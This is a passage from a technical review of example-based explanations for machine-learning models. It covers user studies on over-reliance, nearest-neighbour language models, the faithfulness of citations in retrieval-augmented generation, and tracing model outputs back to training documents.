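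Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as the one for lay people on ImageNet, but the groups are too small to show how much experts benefit.

### Examples from one class or several

When all the examples come from the predicted class, they can show that the input matches that class well, but not that it matches another class better. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, studied this kind of display with 709 lay people, about 60 for each combination of method and image collection. One group used a classifier that predicts by a vote among the 20 nearest training images. They saw up to five of those images from the winning class, so the examples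 had contributed to the prediction. Another group saw only an ordinary network's label and confidence. A third group used a classifier that compares small patches of the images, and saw the five best-matching patches marked on each example.

In the bird task, half of the predictions were wrong. The percentages of right predictions accepted and wrong ones rejected were:

| Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
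|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 89.9 | 41.2 |
| Nearest images from the predicted class | about 96 | 33.2 |
| Images with matching patches marked | 86.0 | 53.5 |

The 96% figure follows from the group's overall accuracy of 64.75%. The plain examples made people more willing to accept any prediction but barely changed their accuracy. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that a search by overall similarity will find an image that looks like the input whether or not the prediction is right.

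People using different classifiers judged different images and mistakes, so the display may not explain the whole difference. A better comparison uses only the patch-comparing classifier. People who saw its examples with the marks averaged 69.7%, and people who saw them without the marks averaged 65.7%. On ImageNet, where most people already know the objects, the marks made no significant difference.

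In a later experiment, reported in *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the classifier the same and varied which classes the examples came from. They showed 33 people the five nearest images from the predicted bird species, and 27 people the nearest image from each of the classifier's five most probable species. The first group rejected 22.3% of the wrong predictions, and the second rejected 49.3%. A user who thinks a photograph looks like the examples of a Caspian tern may change their mind on seeing an Elegant tern that looks more like it.

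The second group also accepted fewer correct predictions, 79.8% against 91.0%. Its overall accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 54.6% for the first group, on a sample in which half of the predictions were wrong. In practice the classifier is right 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, the first group would be right about 83% of the time and the second about 76%. Both would do worse than someone who accepted every prediction, though accepting everything is no use when the human check is meant to catch errors. Showing several species would give more correct decisions only if at least 29% of the predictions were wrong.

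*EPIC* (2025) confirms that people find it harder to judge a model's wrong predictions. Users who saw prototypes chosen to explain a trained image classifier reliably recognised its correct predictions, but rejected only 45% of the wrong ones on one image collection and 29% on another.

### Showing the model's errors on the neighbours

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues gave users more information about each example. Half of the 26 participants, most of whom were experienced with machine learning, judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half chose a person's profession from an online biography.

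Each participant first judged 16 items alone. They then judged the same items in a new order with the model's predictions, while thinking aloud. For eight items, they saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the label the model predicted. The model was wrong on six of the 16 items, an accuracy of 62.5%.

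With examples, people were right 71% of the time in both tasks, compared with about 60% alone. With feature explanations they reached 61% on incomes and 64% on professions. The difference between examples and features came entirely from items where the model was wrong. Summed over both tasks, people made 34 correct decisions out of 78 on those items with examples and 16 out of 78 with features. On items where the model was right, they made 114 correct decisions out of 130 with either kind of explanation.

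The counts also show which examples helped people to overrule a wrong prediction:

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions on wrong predictions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

Nearly all of the advantage over feature explanations came from items where the model had also mislabelled both neighbours. Without those items, people who saw examples were right 25% of the time when the model was wrong, close to the 21% for people who saw features. Two mislabelled neighbours were a reliable warning of a wrong prediction, because the model never mislabelled both neighbours of an item it predicted correctly. In their comments, most participants who saw two errors looked for reasons to reject the prediction.

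This warning may not appear with neural networks. Chen and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the forests evidently mislabelled some of their own training examples. A deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so nearly every neighbour would appear with a correct prediction. A developer could divide the training data into parts and label each part with a network trained on the others. The display would then show how well that kind of network predicts items it was not trained on, but the predictions would not come from the network in use.

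The search also chose examples by distances between census features or word counts, which had little to do with how the random forests compared items. The results therefore show that people can use neighbours and the model's errors on them, but not that a search in the model's own representation would work better.

Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the predictions without explanations, so they could only show that examples reduced over-reliance compared with feature explanations. When the model was wrong, people with examples were about as accurate as they had been on their own. They also outperformed the model overall only because the study included so many of its errors. At the models' real accuracies of 80.8% and 75.4%, people who behaved the same way would make about 81% and 76% of decisions correctly, practically the same as if they accepted every prediction.

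### Advice after a first decision

Casolin and colleagues included the missing group. They asked 274 people to identify the bird species in 12 photographs, with a reference picture for each species. Participants first chose a species alone, then saw the system's suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion was right for seven of the 12 photographs. One group saw only the suggestion, and the other groups also saw either a map of important pixels, the two nearest training images, or training images with important pixels marked. The two nearest images were those with the highest cosine similarity in the last convolutional layer, and participants saw them without labels or the model's predictions.

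A first decision makes it possible to measure reliance more exactly. If someone answers correctly alone and keeps the answer after seeing the suggestion, the suggestion did not cause the success. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculated two shares, based on measures by Schemmer and colleagues:

- relative AI reliance: of the photographs that a person got wrong alone and the system got right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer;
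- relative self-reliance: of the photographs that a person got right alone and the system got wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

They calculated both for each person and then averaged them, because otherwise people who start with many mistakes would dominate the first measure and people who start with few would dominate the second. Someone with no photographs of the relevant kind would give 0/0, which they counted as 50%. The results in percent were:

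| Shown with the suggestion | Accuracy alone | Final accuracy | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 59.7 | 66.9 | 41.1 | 88.8 |
| Important pixels | 61.4 | 65.5 | 33.1 | 83.7 |
| Two nearest images | 58.1 | 65.4 | 49.0 | 79.3 |
| Nearest images with pixels marked | 57.8 | 63.4 | 50.4 | 72.7 |

Accuracy rose by about seven points both with the suggestion alone and with the plain examples, so the examples gave no extra benefit. People who saw examples followed correct suggestions more often, but they also abandoned their own correct answers more often when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in self-reliance compared with the suggestion alone is statistically significant when the two example groups are combined, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 24.6 points, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

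In a second part, participants had to guess the system's suggestion from the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong and both training images showed the suggested species, people who saw examples guessed it about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only important pixels. They had evidently learned something about the model from the examples, but knowing which species it suggested did not help them judge whether the suggestion was right.

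### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different displays and compared them with different alternatives:

| Study | Source of the examples | True labels and model's errors visible | Compared with | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, birds | predicted class | no errors shown | no examples | higher |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, birds | five probable classes | no errors shown | examples from the predicted class | lower |
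| Chen and colleagues, incomes and professions | any class | both | feature explanations | lower |
| Casolin and colleagues, birds | any class | neither | no examples | higher |

Over-reliance fell when the display could include evidence against the prediction, either an example from a competing class or a mistake by the model, and rose when the examples mostly supported the prediction. In Casolin and colleagues' main task, both training images showed the suggested species for all but two of the photographs, so even an unrestricted search rarely returned an image of another species.

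An earlier study by Wang and Yin fits this account. Chen and colleagues report that the study always showed users one example from the predicted class and one from another class, and used only examples that the model had labelled correctly. Users saw a competing class but no sign of the model's errors, and they made no better decisions with the examples than with feature explanations. A competing class may therefore not be enough if its example isn't similar to the input.

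As the last column shows, neither study in which over-reliance fell included a group that saw the prediction alone. Feature explanations and one-sided examples can themselves increase over-reliance, so a display that does better than either may still do no better than showing the prediction alone. Examples with visible errors are the most promising display but the least well tested, because no experiment here compares them with the prediction alone.

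The studies also differ in whether people can judge the task themselves. People can compare everyday objects in ImageNet with what they already know, but pictures of two kinds of tern are of little use to someone who can't tell them apart. People need less knowledge to use the model's errors on neighbours. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five people who scored lowest on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. In the bird study by Casolin and colleagues, people with low scores also seemed to gain most from examples on hard photographs, though the difference was not statistically significant.

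People who decide alone first may be more reluctant to adopt the model's answer. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by separating the two rounds, and participants often did not recognise the repeated items. Casolin and colleagues asked for the second answer immediately, with the first still visible. This procedure could have raised self-reliance in all their groups, but it can't explain why self-reliance was lower with examples than without, because every group followed it.

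People also have to make the effort to examine the examples. Casolin and colleagues report that Vasconcelos and colleagues found, across five studies, that over-reliance can fall when explanations are easier to understand, and that people use explanations more when good performance is rewarded. Chen and colleagues' participants had to explain their thinking aloud, which probably made them look more closely than an ordinary user would.

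### Preference, trust and fairness

Users may prefer explanations that help them less, so asking for their preferences does not replace these measurements. In Chen and colleagues' study, 11 people preferred feature explanations and 10 preferred examples, but seven of the 11 who preferred features made better decisions with examples. In interviews for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app found whole-image examples intuitive but uninformative. They tended to prefer prototypes that marked the relevant parts of the bird.

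Explanations can also build trust among people who doubt their quality. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), clinicians considered explanations for a model that predicted deaths in hospital from clinical notes. They criticised the accuracy and effectiveness of retrieving similar patients, but this method built more trust than highlighting words in the notes. The clinicians apparently valued having evidence even when they had reservations about it.

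*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two groups of 25 people who had to anticipate the decisions of a program driving a simulated racing car. Prototypical situations helped people anticipate the program's failures but did not raise their overall confidence, so a test that measured only confidence would not have shown the benefit.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how fair people find automated decisions. The style of explanation affected people's judgments mainly when the same person saw several styles. When each person saw only one style, differences between the scenarios hid any effect. A person affected by a real decision usually sees one explanation, so a preference found by comparing styles may have little effect on how fair that decision seems.

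*Explaining Models* (2019) separates two questions about explanations of a model that predicts reoffending: whether people judge a style of explanation to be fairer, and whether it helps them notice unfairness in the model. Suppose a model treats two groups of defendants differently for no good reason. A similar past case with the same outcome might reassure people that the model is consistent, while a similar case from the other group with a different outcome could expose the unequal treatment. If the model is unfair, a higher fairness rating is a sign that the explanation has failed.

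### A test protocol

A developer who wants to know whether retrieved examples help should compare at least four displays:

- the prediction alone;
- the prediction with random training examples;
- the prediction with the nearest examples from the predicted class;
- the prediction with the nearest examples from several probable classes.

The random examples should have the predicted label, like the nearest examples in the third display. The difference between those two groups shows the effect of similarity, and the difference between random examples and the prediction alone shows the effect of seeing any supporting example. Another group could see neighbours from a general similarity search that does not use the model. If those neighbours help as much as the model's, the model's own representation adds nothing for the user. A separate group should see the model's errors on the neighbours,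 because adding them to only one of the four displays would mix their effect with that of the display.

The test itself has five steps:

1. Choose items that were not in the training data, half with right predictions and half with wrong ones, and record how often the model errs in normal use.
2. Assign each person at random to one display, with the same items and predictions in every group.
3. Ask for an answer and a confidence rating before the person sees the prediction, again after the prediction, and again after the examples.
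4. Give no feedback until the end, so that people do not adjust their trust from one item to the next.
5. Afterwards, ask people to judge some new items alone.

The repeated questions in the third step separate the prediction's effect from the explanation's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this method with visual puzzles. Accuracy improved after people saw the AI system's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. A single question at the end would not have shown that accuracy improved before people saw the explanation. Because answering before seeing the advice can change how people react to it, the developer should also test a group that sees everything at once, as users normally would.

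The last step is to check whether the examples make people worse at the task when they later do it without the system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a study of architectural styles in which incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy with the system and their ability to do the task without it afterwards.

The number of judgements matters more than the number of items on the screen. To detect a drop in over-reliance from 50% to 40% with the usual 80% probability, a study needs about 385 independent judgements of wrong predictions in each group. If each person judges ten wrong predictions, each group needs at least 39 people, and in practice more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Language models can stand in for people when a developer tries out the questions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses models as stand-ins, with a prompt that contains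 two nearest neighbours, their true labels and the predictions for them. The final test still needs people, since the aim is to find out what persuades them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists accuracy, agreement with the system, switching, over-reliance and under-reliance as separate measures. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) shows why they have to be separate. Seeing a language model's reasoning made users accept more of its right answers but also more of its wrong ones.

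The following invented results show how the measures can diverge. Each group judges 100 right and 100 wrong predictions, and the last column recalculates accuracy for a model that is right 90% of the time:

| Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted (over-reliance) | All predictions accepted (persuasion) | Correct decisions in the test | Correct decisions in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
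| Prediction alone | 80 | 50 | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| Random examples | 84 | 56 | 70% | 64% | 80% |
| Nearest, predicted class | 92 | 68 | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Nearest, several classes | 84 | 36 | 60% | 74% | 82% |

Users accept the most predictions, nearly all of them, when they see the nearest examples from the predicted class. This gives them the best accuracy in normal use, because most predictions are right, but they also accept the most wrong predictions. Even random examples raise acceptance by five points, a third of the rise from the nearest examples.

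The best display depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In normal use, 900 of every 1,000 predictions are right and 100 are wrong. People who see examples from several classes would reject 144 of the right predictions and accept 36 of the wrong ones. If wrongly rejecting a prediction does 1 unit of harm and wrongly accepting one does c units, the total harm is 144 + 36c. Accepting every prediction does 100c units of harm. The two totals are equal at c = 2.25. Below that figure, checking predictions with any of these displays does more harm than it prevents. Above it, the display with several classes does the least harm, although it is the least persuasive of the four.

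## Language models that look up stored text while predicting

Unlike a classifier with a short list of labels, a language model chooses each token it writes from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An ordinary language model does this using only its weights. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) gave a trained model a store of text to search at every step, so that particular passages add a measurable amount to each prediction.

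### From stored contexts to a probability

The nearest-neighbour language model works in five steps:

1. Run the trained model over a collection of text. For every token, store the representation of the text before it, together with the token itself.
2. When predicting, compute the representation of the new text and find the k stored contexts at the smallest squared distance d from it.
3. Give each of these contexts a weight of e^(−d), and divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
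4. Add up the weights of the contexts that have the same next token. The sum is that token's neighbour probability, p_kNN. A token that follows none of the k contexts gets zero.
5. Mix this with the language model's own probability, p_LM:

p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM.

In the main experiment, the store held the 103 million tokens of Wikipedia that the model had trained on, so the neighbours were training examples. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 neighbours and a λ of 0.25, which worked best on held-out text.

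One of their examples is a singer's biography that breaks off after stating that she first appeared in an opera as Micaela in "Bizet's". The next word is "Carmen". The language model gave it a probability of 0.167 and the neighbours gave it 0.624, so the mixture is

0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.156 + 0.125 = 0.281.

The neighbours therefore supply 55% of the final probability. Khandelwal and colleagues list the weights of three of them, which is enough to divide the total further:

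| Source | Next word | Weight among neighbours | Added to "Carmen" | Share of final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on operas that Mahler brought to a theatre | Carmen | 0.356 | 0.089 | 31.6% |
| Sentence on London premieres at a theatre | Carmen | 0.069 | 0.017 | 6.1% |
| Sentence on a piano piece with themes from *Carmen* | opera | 0.094 | 0 | 0% |
| The other 1,021 neighbours | various | 0.482 | 0.050 | 17.7% |
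| The language model's own prediction | – | – | 0.125 | 44.5% |

A user who sees the Mahler sentence sees the source of almost a third of the probability. That is far more than ten training edges could supply in the dependency parser, because close contexts get most of the weight here, as they do in the neighbourhood models. In another example, one sentence about the same rugby tour had 99.8% of the neighbour weight and supplied 73% of the final probability. Khandelwal and colleagues picked these examples because the lookup did much better than the model alone, so such large shares are not typical. If the language model already gives a word a probability of 0.99 and the same word follows every neighbour, the neighbours supply only 25% of the final probability.

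A large share also doesn't mean that the neighbours decided which word came first. Suppose that the language model had preferred "opera", with a probability of 0.30, and that only the one neighbour in the table led to "opera". The mixture would give "opera" 0.25 × 0.094 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.248, less than the 0.281 for "Carmen", so the neighbours would have changed the answer. If the language model had already ranked "Carmen" first, the neighbours could have had the same 55% share but would only have made the answer more probable. A display could report both the share and whether the neighbours changed the answer, since a program can compute them without retraining.

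The remaining 45% also depends on the training examples, because the Mahler sentence helped to train the weights, and deleting it from the store would not undo that. Another design keeps facts out of the weights from the start and has the model look them up. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) audited such a model and found that it still produced the deleted answer from its weights in only 0.11% of 12,228 deletions. In a model like this, the stored entry is much closer to being the only source of the fact.

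The explanation also covers only one token, so an answer of 50 tokens has 50 separate lists of neighbours, or 51,200 stored contexts in all. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses the same kind of store to attribute individual tokens of an answer to parts of the text supplied to the model.

### Why the lookup helps

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each word that came next. A perplexity of 16 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 words. The lookup reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store contained only text the model had trained on.

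Finding apt passages and copying their next words may account for only part of the gain from looking up stored text. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested this on a model of their own, whose perplexity fell from 21.75 to about 19.1 with the lookup. The lookup compares representations taken just before the network's final feed-forward step, while the ordinary output uses the representation after it. The researchers removed the store and trained a second output layer on the earlier representation, with one vector for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Mixing the two outputs lowered perplexity to 20.35, which they estimated was about 55% of the gain from the lookup, without retrieving any text.

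The search method also affected the predictions. Exact search through 150 million stored contexts is slow, so these models use approximate search. Xu and colleagues expected this to reduce accuracy, but approximate search gave a perplexity of 19.17, which is better than the 19.74 from exact search. They suspect that the exact neighbours fit the training text too closely. The difference shrank but did not disappear when they tuned the temperature, a number that divides all the distances before the exponential.

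Temperature changes how much each neighbour appears to contribute to a prediction. In the Bizet example, the Mahler sentence has 5.2 times the weight of the sentence about London premieres. At a temperature of 2 the ratio would be about 2.3, the square root of 5.2, and at 10 it would be about 1.2. The same neighbours in the same order could look like one dominant source or several nearly equal ones, depending on a setting that developers choose for its effect on perplexity.

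The contributions in the table are still the actual terms of the sum that produced the prediction. But if a layer without stored passages can supply over half of the average benefit, much of what the neighbours contribute is general information about which words fit, and other passages might have contributed the same information.

The stored text does help, however. Perplexity kept falling almost in proportion as Xu and colleagues enlarged the store, and giving each token several trained vectors did not close the gap. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a model until it reproduced its training text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the original model. This lowered perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the lookup on the same text.

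Khandelwal and colleagues thought the lookup helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts, where a reader would most want to see a source. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found the opposite for rare next words. Using GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, they compared p_kNN with p_LM for words of different frequency. The neighbours gave higher probabilities than the model only for words that occurred more than about 100,000 times in the store. For words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences, such as "FreeBSD", the neighbours did clearly worse, and most of these words did not appear among the retrieved neighbours.

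When none of the neighbours is followed by the right word, p_kNN for that word is zero and the mixture cuts the model's own probability by a quarter. If the model still predicts the word, the neighbours explain none of the prediction, even if they look relevant. A display should therefore show only contexts followed by the predicted word, and indicate when there are none.

### Better recall without better reasoning

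Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added the lookup to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. One store held 610 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on text of its own kind. The lookup often slightly improved results on tasks such as judging sentiment or topic, but usually worsened them on questions that required reasoning. Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general-text store and to 13.5% with the textbook store.

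To see whether poor retrieval was to blame, Geng and colleagues built stores that contained the test questions with their answers, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours:

| Questions | Score without lookup | Score with the answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions (questions typed into a search engine) | 23.6 | 46.4 |
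| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Better retrieval would evidently help a lot, but scores on the last two sets stayed below 50 even when the answer was in the list. The model can therefore fail to give the right answer even when a retrieved passage contains it.

Individual cases are more informative about explanation. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. With the lookup it answered Asda, because one of the nearest contexts ended in "Supermarket giant" and was followed by "Asda". That neighbour explains the error very well, though it is a poor reason to believe the answer. A developer who sees it learns that the search treated "giant" and "largest" as nearly the same.

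In a sentiment task, the model alone classified a favourable film comment as negative, but with the mathematics store it correctly predicted "positive". The neighbours included a textbook sentence about coding data so that higher scores indicate a more "positive" attitude, and another that used the word "good" in a remark about the Intermediate Value Theorem. They raised the probability of the right word even though they had nothing to do with the film. These neighbours faithfully reflect how the model computed its answer, but they give no reason to trust it, and a user who checked only the answer would not suspect that it depended on unrelated text.

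The lookup also cannot fully explain an answer that requires combining facts, even when the answer is correct. When a model had to name an actor who appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the neighbours came from passages about *Stargate SG-1* alone, each followed by the name of someone in that series, and the model gave one of those names. A neighbour can show which word followed a similar piece of text, but no single neighbour shows the step that joins one passage to another.

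### When the system cites documents

Many question-answering systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation. A search engine finds a few passages for the question, a program adds them to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer with numbered citations. These passages are usually not training examples, and the search often matches them to the question by shared words rather than by the model's representations. The passages are part of the model's input, so no λ separates their contribution from that of the weights.

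The difference between an explanation that convinces and one that is true of the model also applies here. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model could produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but not faithful, and the text would look exactly the same if the model had taken the answer from the passage.

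A correct but unfaithful citation still lets a reader check the answer, which a similar training example rarely does. Where the model got the answer does matter when readers cannot easily judge the passage and rely on the citation instead, as Wallat and colleagues fear in law and medicine. The doctors followed advice more often when it appeared to have a source, which suggests that this risk is real.

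Testing whether a model used a retrieved passage is easier than testing whether it used a training example, because a researcher can change the passage and repeat the question without retraining the model. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They appended a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens, to an unrelated passage. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" does not make such a passage support the answer. The researchers then repeated the question and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

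The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had treated it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages measure how often a planted phrase leads the model to cite the passage containing it, not how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract comes close to presenting the 57% figure that way.

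Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test using the same passages without the planted phrase as a control. The control was essential for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere. When they counted every citation of such a passage, the rates were 79% to 90% with the planted phrase and 100% without it, because they had selected only passages that the model already cited. They therefore counted only citations attached to the sentence from which the phrase came.

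In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in a relevant passage that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, had not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, the model had cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

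The much lower rates may come from the different model, the prompt, the choice of words or the way of counting, so they don't show that the 57% is wrong. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this was the case.

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more reliable. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one did so three points more often on the web texts. The comparison could have detected a change of about seven points, but Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as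 they had in training.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests that citing may run in parallel to answering inside a language model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop. Whether the model cited depended heavily on whether a name such as "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and less than they had expected on the representation at the answer word. However, they studied one model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced the answer.

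### Changing the fact instead of the citation

A planted phrase tests what makes a model cite a passage. To find out where the answer came from, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced the answer (a date or other number) with a false one wherever it occurred in the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, while one that repeats the original, which is no longer in the prompt, has answered from its weights. One model answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967. Its citation was faithful even though the answer was false, because the model had used the passage it cited.

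On questions about Wikipedia facts, the share of answers that came from the model's weights rose from 1.2% for the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, the smallest, to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation. An earlier version of the test left the original value in some passage titles, and correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

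The result also depends on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the first row is the best estimate of how often these models disregard a plausible source. However, before the edit, the passage and the weights usually support the same answer, and either might have been enough to produce it. A switch to the false value therefore shows that a passage can override the weights, but not that the original answer depended on the passage. Researchers face the same difficulty when they remove a few redundant training examples and retrain.

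Abbas and colleagues tried to recognise unused citations without asking the question again. Automatic checkers, which judge whether a passage supports a statement, did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues say this is because the model chooses citations that agree with its answer. But they had removed the value from their edited passages, so no citation there could agree with an answer the model drew from its weights. In these cases the checkers had overlooked a wrong number. The explanation is more convincing for ordinary use, where the passage does agree with the answer and even a perfect checker would approve the citation.

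A better signal compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. But this mostly detected whether the model could have answered without them. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, yet it still followed the edited passage for 191 of those. At best, 45% of the flagged claims had come from the weights, so most warnings would have been false. For now, a developer who needs to know whether an answer depends on its cited passage has to change the passage and run the model again.

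## Tracing a language model's output to similar training documents

An ordinary language model answers from its weights alone, so anyone who wants to connect an answer with training documents has to look for them afterwards. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aims of such a search. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support an output, and contributive attribution means finding the data that shaped it. If a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, an encyclopedia article with the same fact supports the answer, whether or not the model learned it there. The model may have learned it from dozens of other pages, or guessed Warsaw from pages about other Polish scientists.

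Removing documents and retraining gives noisy results even with small classifiers, and it takes too much compute to repeat for each output of a large language model. Researchers instead score the training documents by matching words, comparing representations or estimating influence from gradients. All three methods require access to the training data, which many developers keep private.

### Matching words

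BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains. With common settings, each query word w adds

idf(w) × 2.5 f / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 r)),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document and r is the document's length divided by the average length. The factor idf(w) is larger the fewer documents contain the word, so "Curie" counts for much more than "born". In a document of average length, one occurrence adds 1 × idf(w), ten add 2.2 × idf(w), and no number of repetitions can add more than 2.5 × idf(w). The calculation does not involve the language model at all.

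Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, match whole stretches of text instead. Their system searches the full training data of the open language model OLMo, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for the version with 32 billion weights. It has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence or split a word.
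2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the smallest products. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, with the prompt and the response together as the query.

The search is fast, taking about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens, because the developers sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it. A program takes the response from a given word onwards and finds where that text would fit in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries must then contain the longest match, just as looking up a misspelt word in a dictionary leads to the words that share the most opening letters with it.

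The second step removes matches that are weak evidence of a link. If five tokens each have a frequency of 1 in 100, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻¹⁰, so a text of 4.6 trillion independent tokens would contain that sequence about 460 times. If each has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the expected number is about 0.005. Real tokens are not independent, so common phrases appear far more often than this, but a long sequence of rare tokens is still much better evidence of a link than a sequence of common ones.

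A person rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, the relevance of the top documents for 98 conversations. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues later improved the settings using ratings from a language model, whose average rating for the top five rose from 1.28 to 1.50.

A training document may be relevant to a model's output without having caused it. In one case from Liu and colleagues, OLMo solved a competition problem, and its line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 as 210 also appeared in the training data. A model that can do this calculation might write the same line without having seen it. Liu and colleagues expect documents with matching words to be influential, but they warn users not to treat them as causes, or even as supporting evidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing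 the matches as memorised content. Its example is a response about Celine Dion, where one match reads "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A model could easily write that without having memorised any particular page.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source than a method that compares sets of small fragments. This is because each new name breaks the match into short pieces that many files share.

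*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral questions back to its training data. Of the tokens that matched training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so it could contain few matched tokens. Still, the result means that word matching does little to explain why the model reached its decision.

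### Searching by representation in Steerling-8B

A search by representation can find documents that share no wording with the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such a search for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. The search works as follows:

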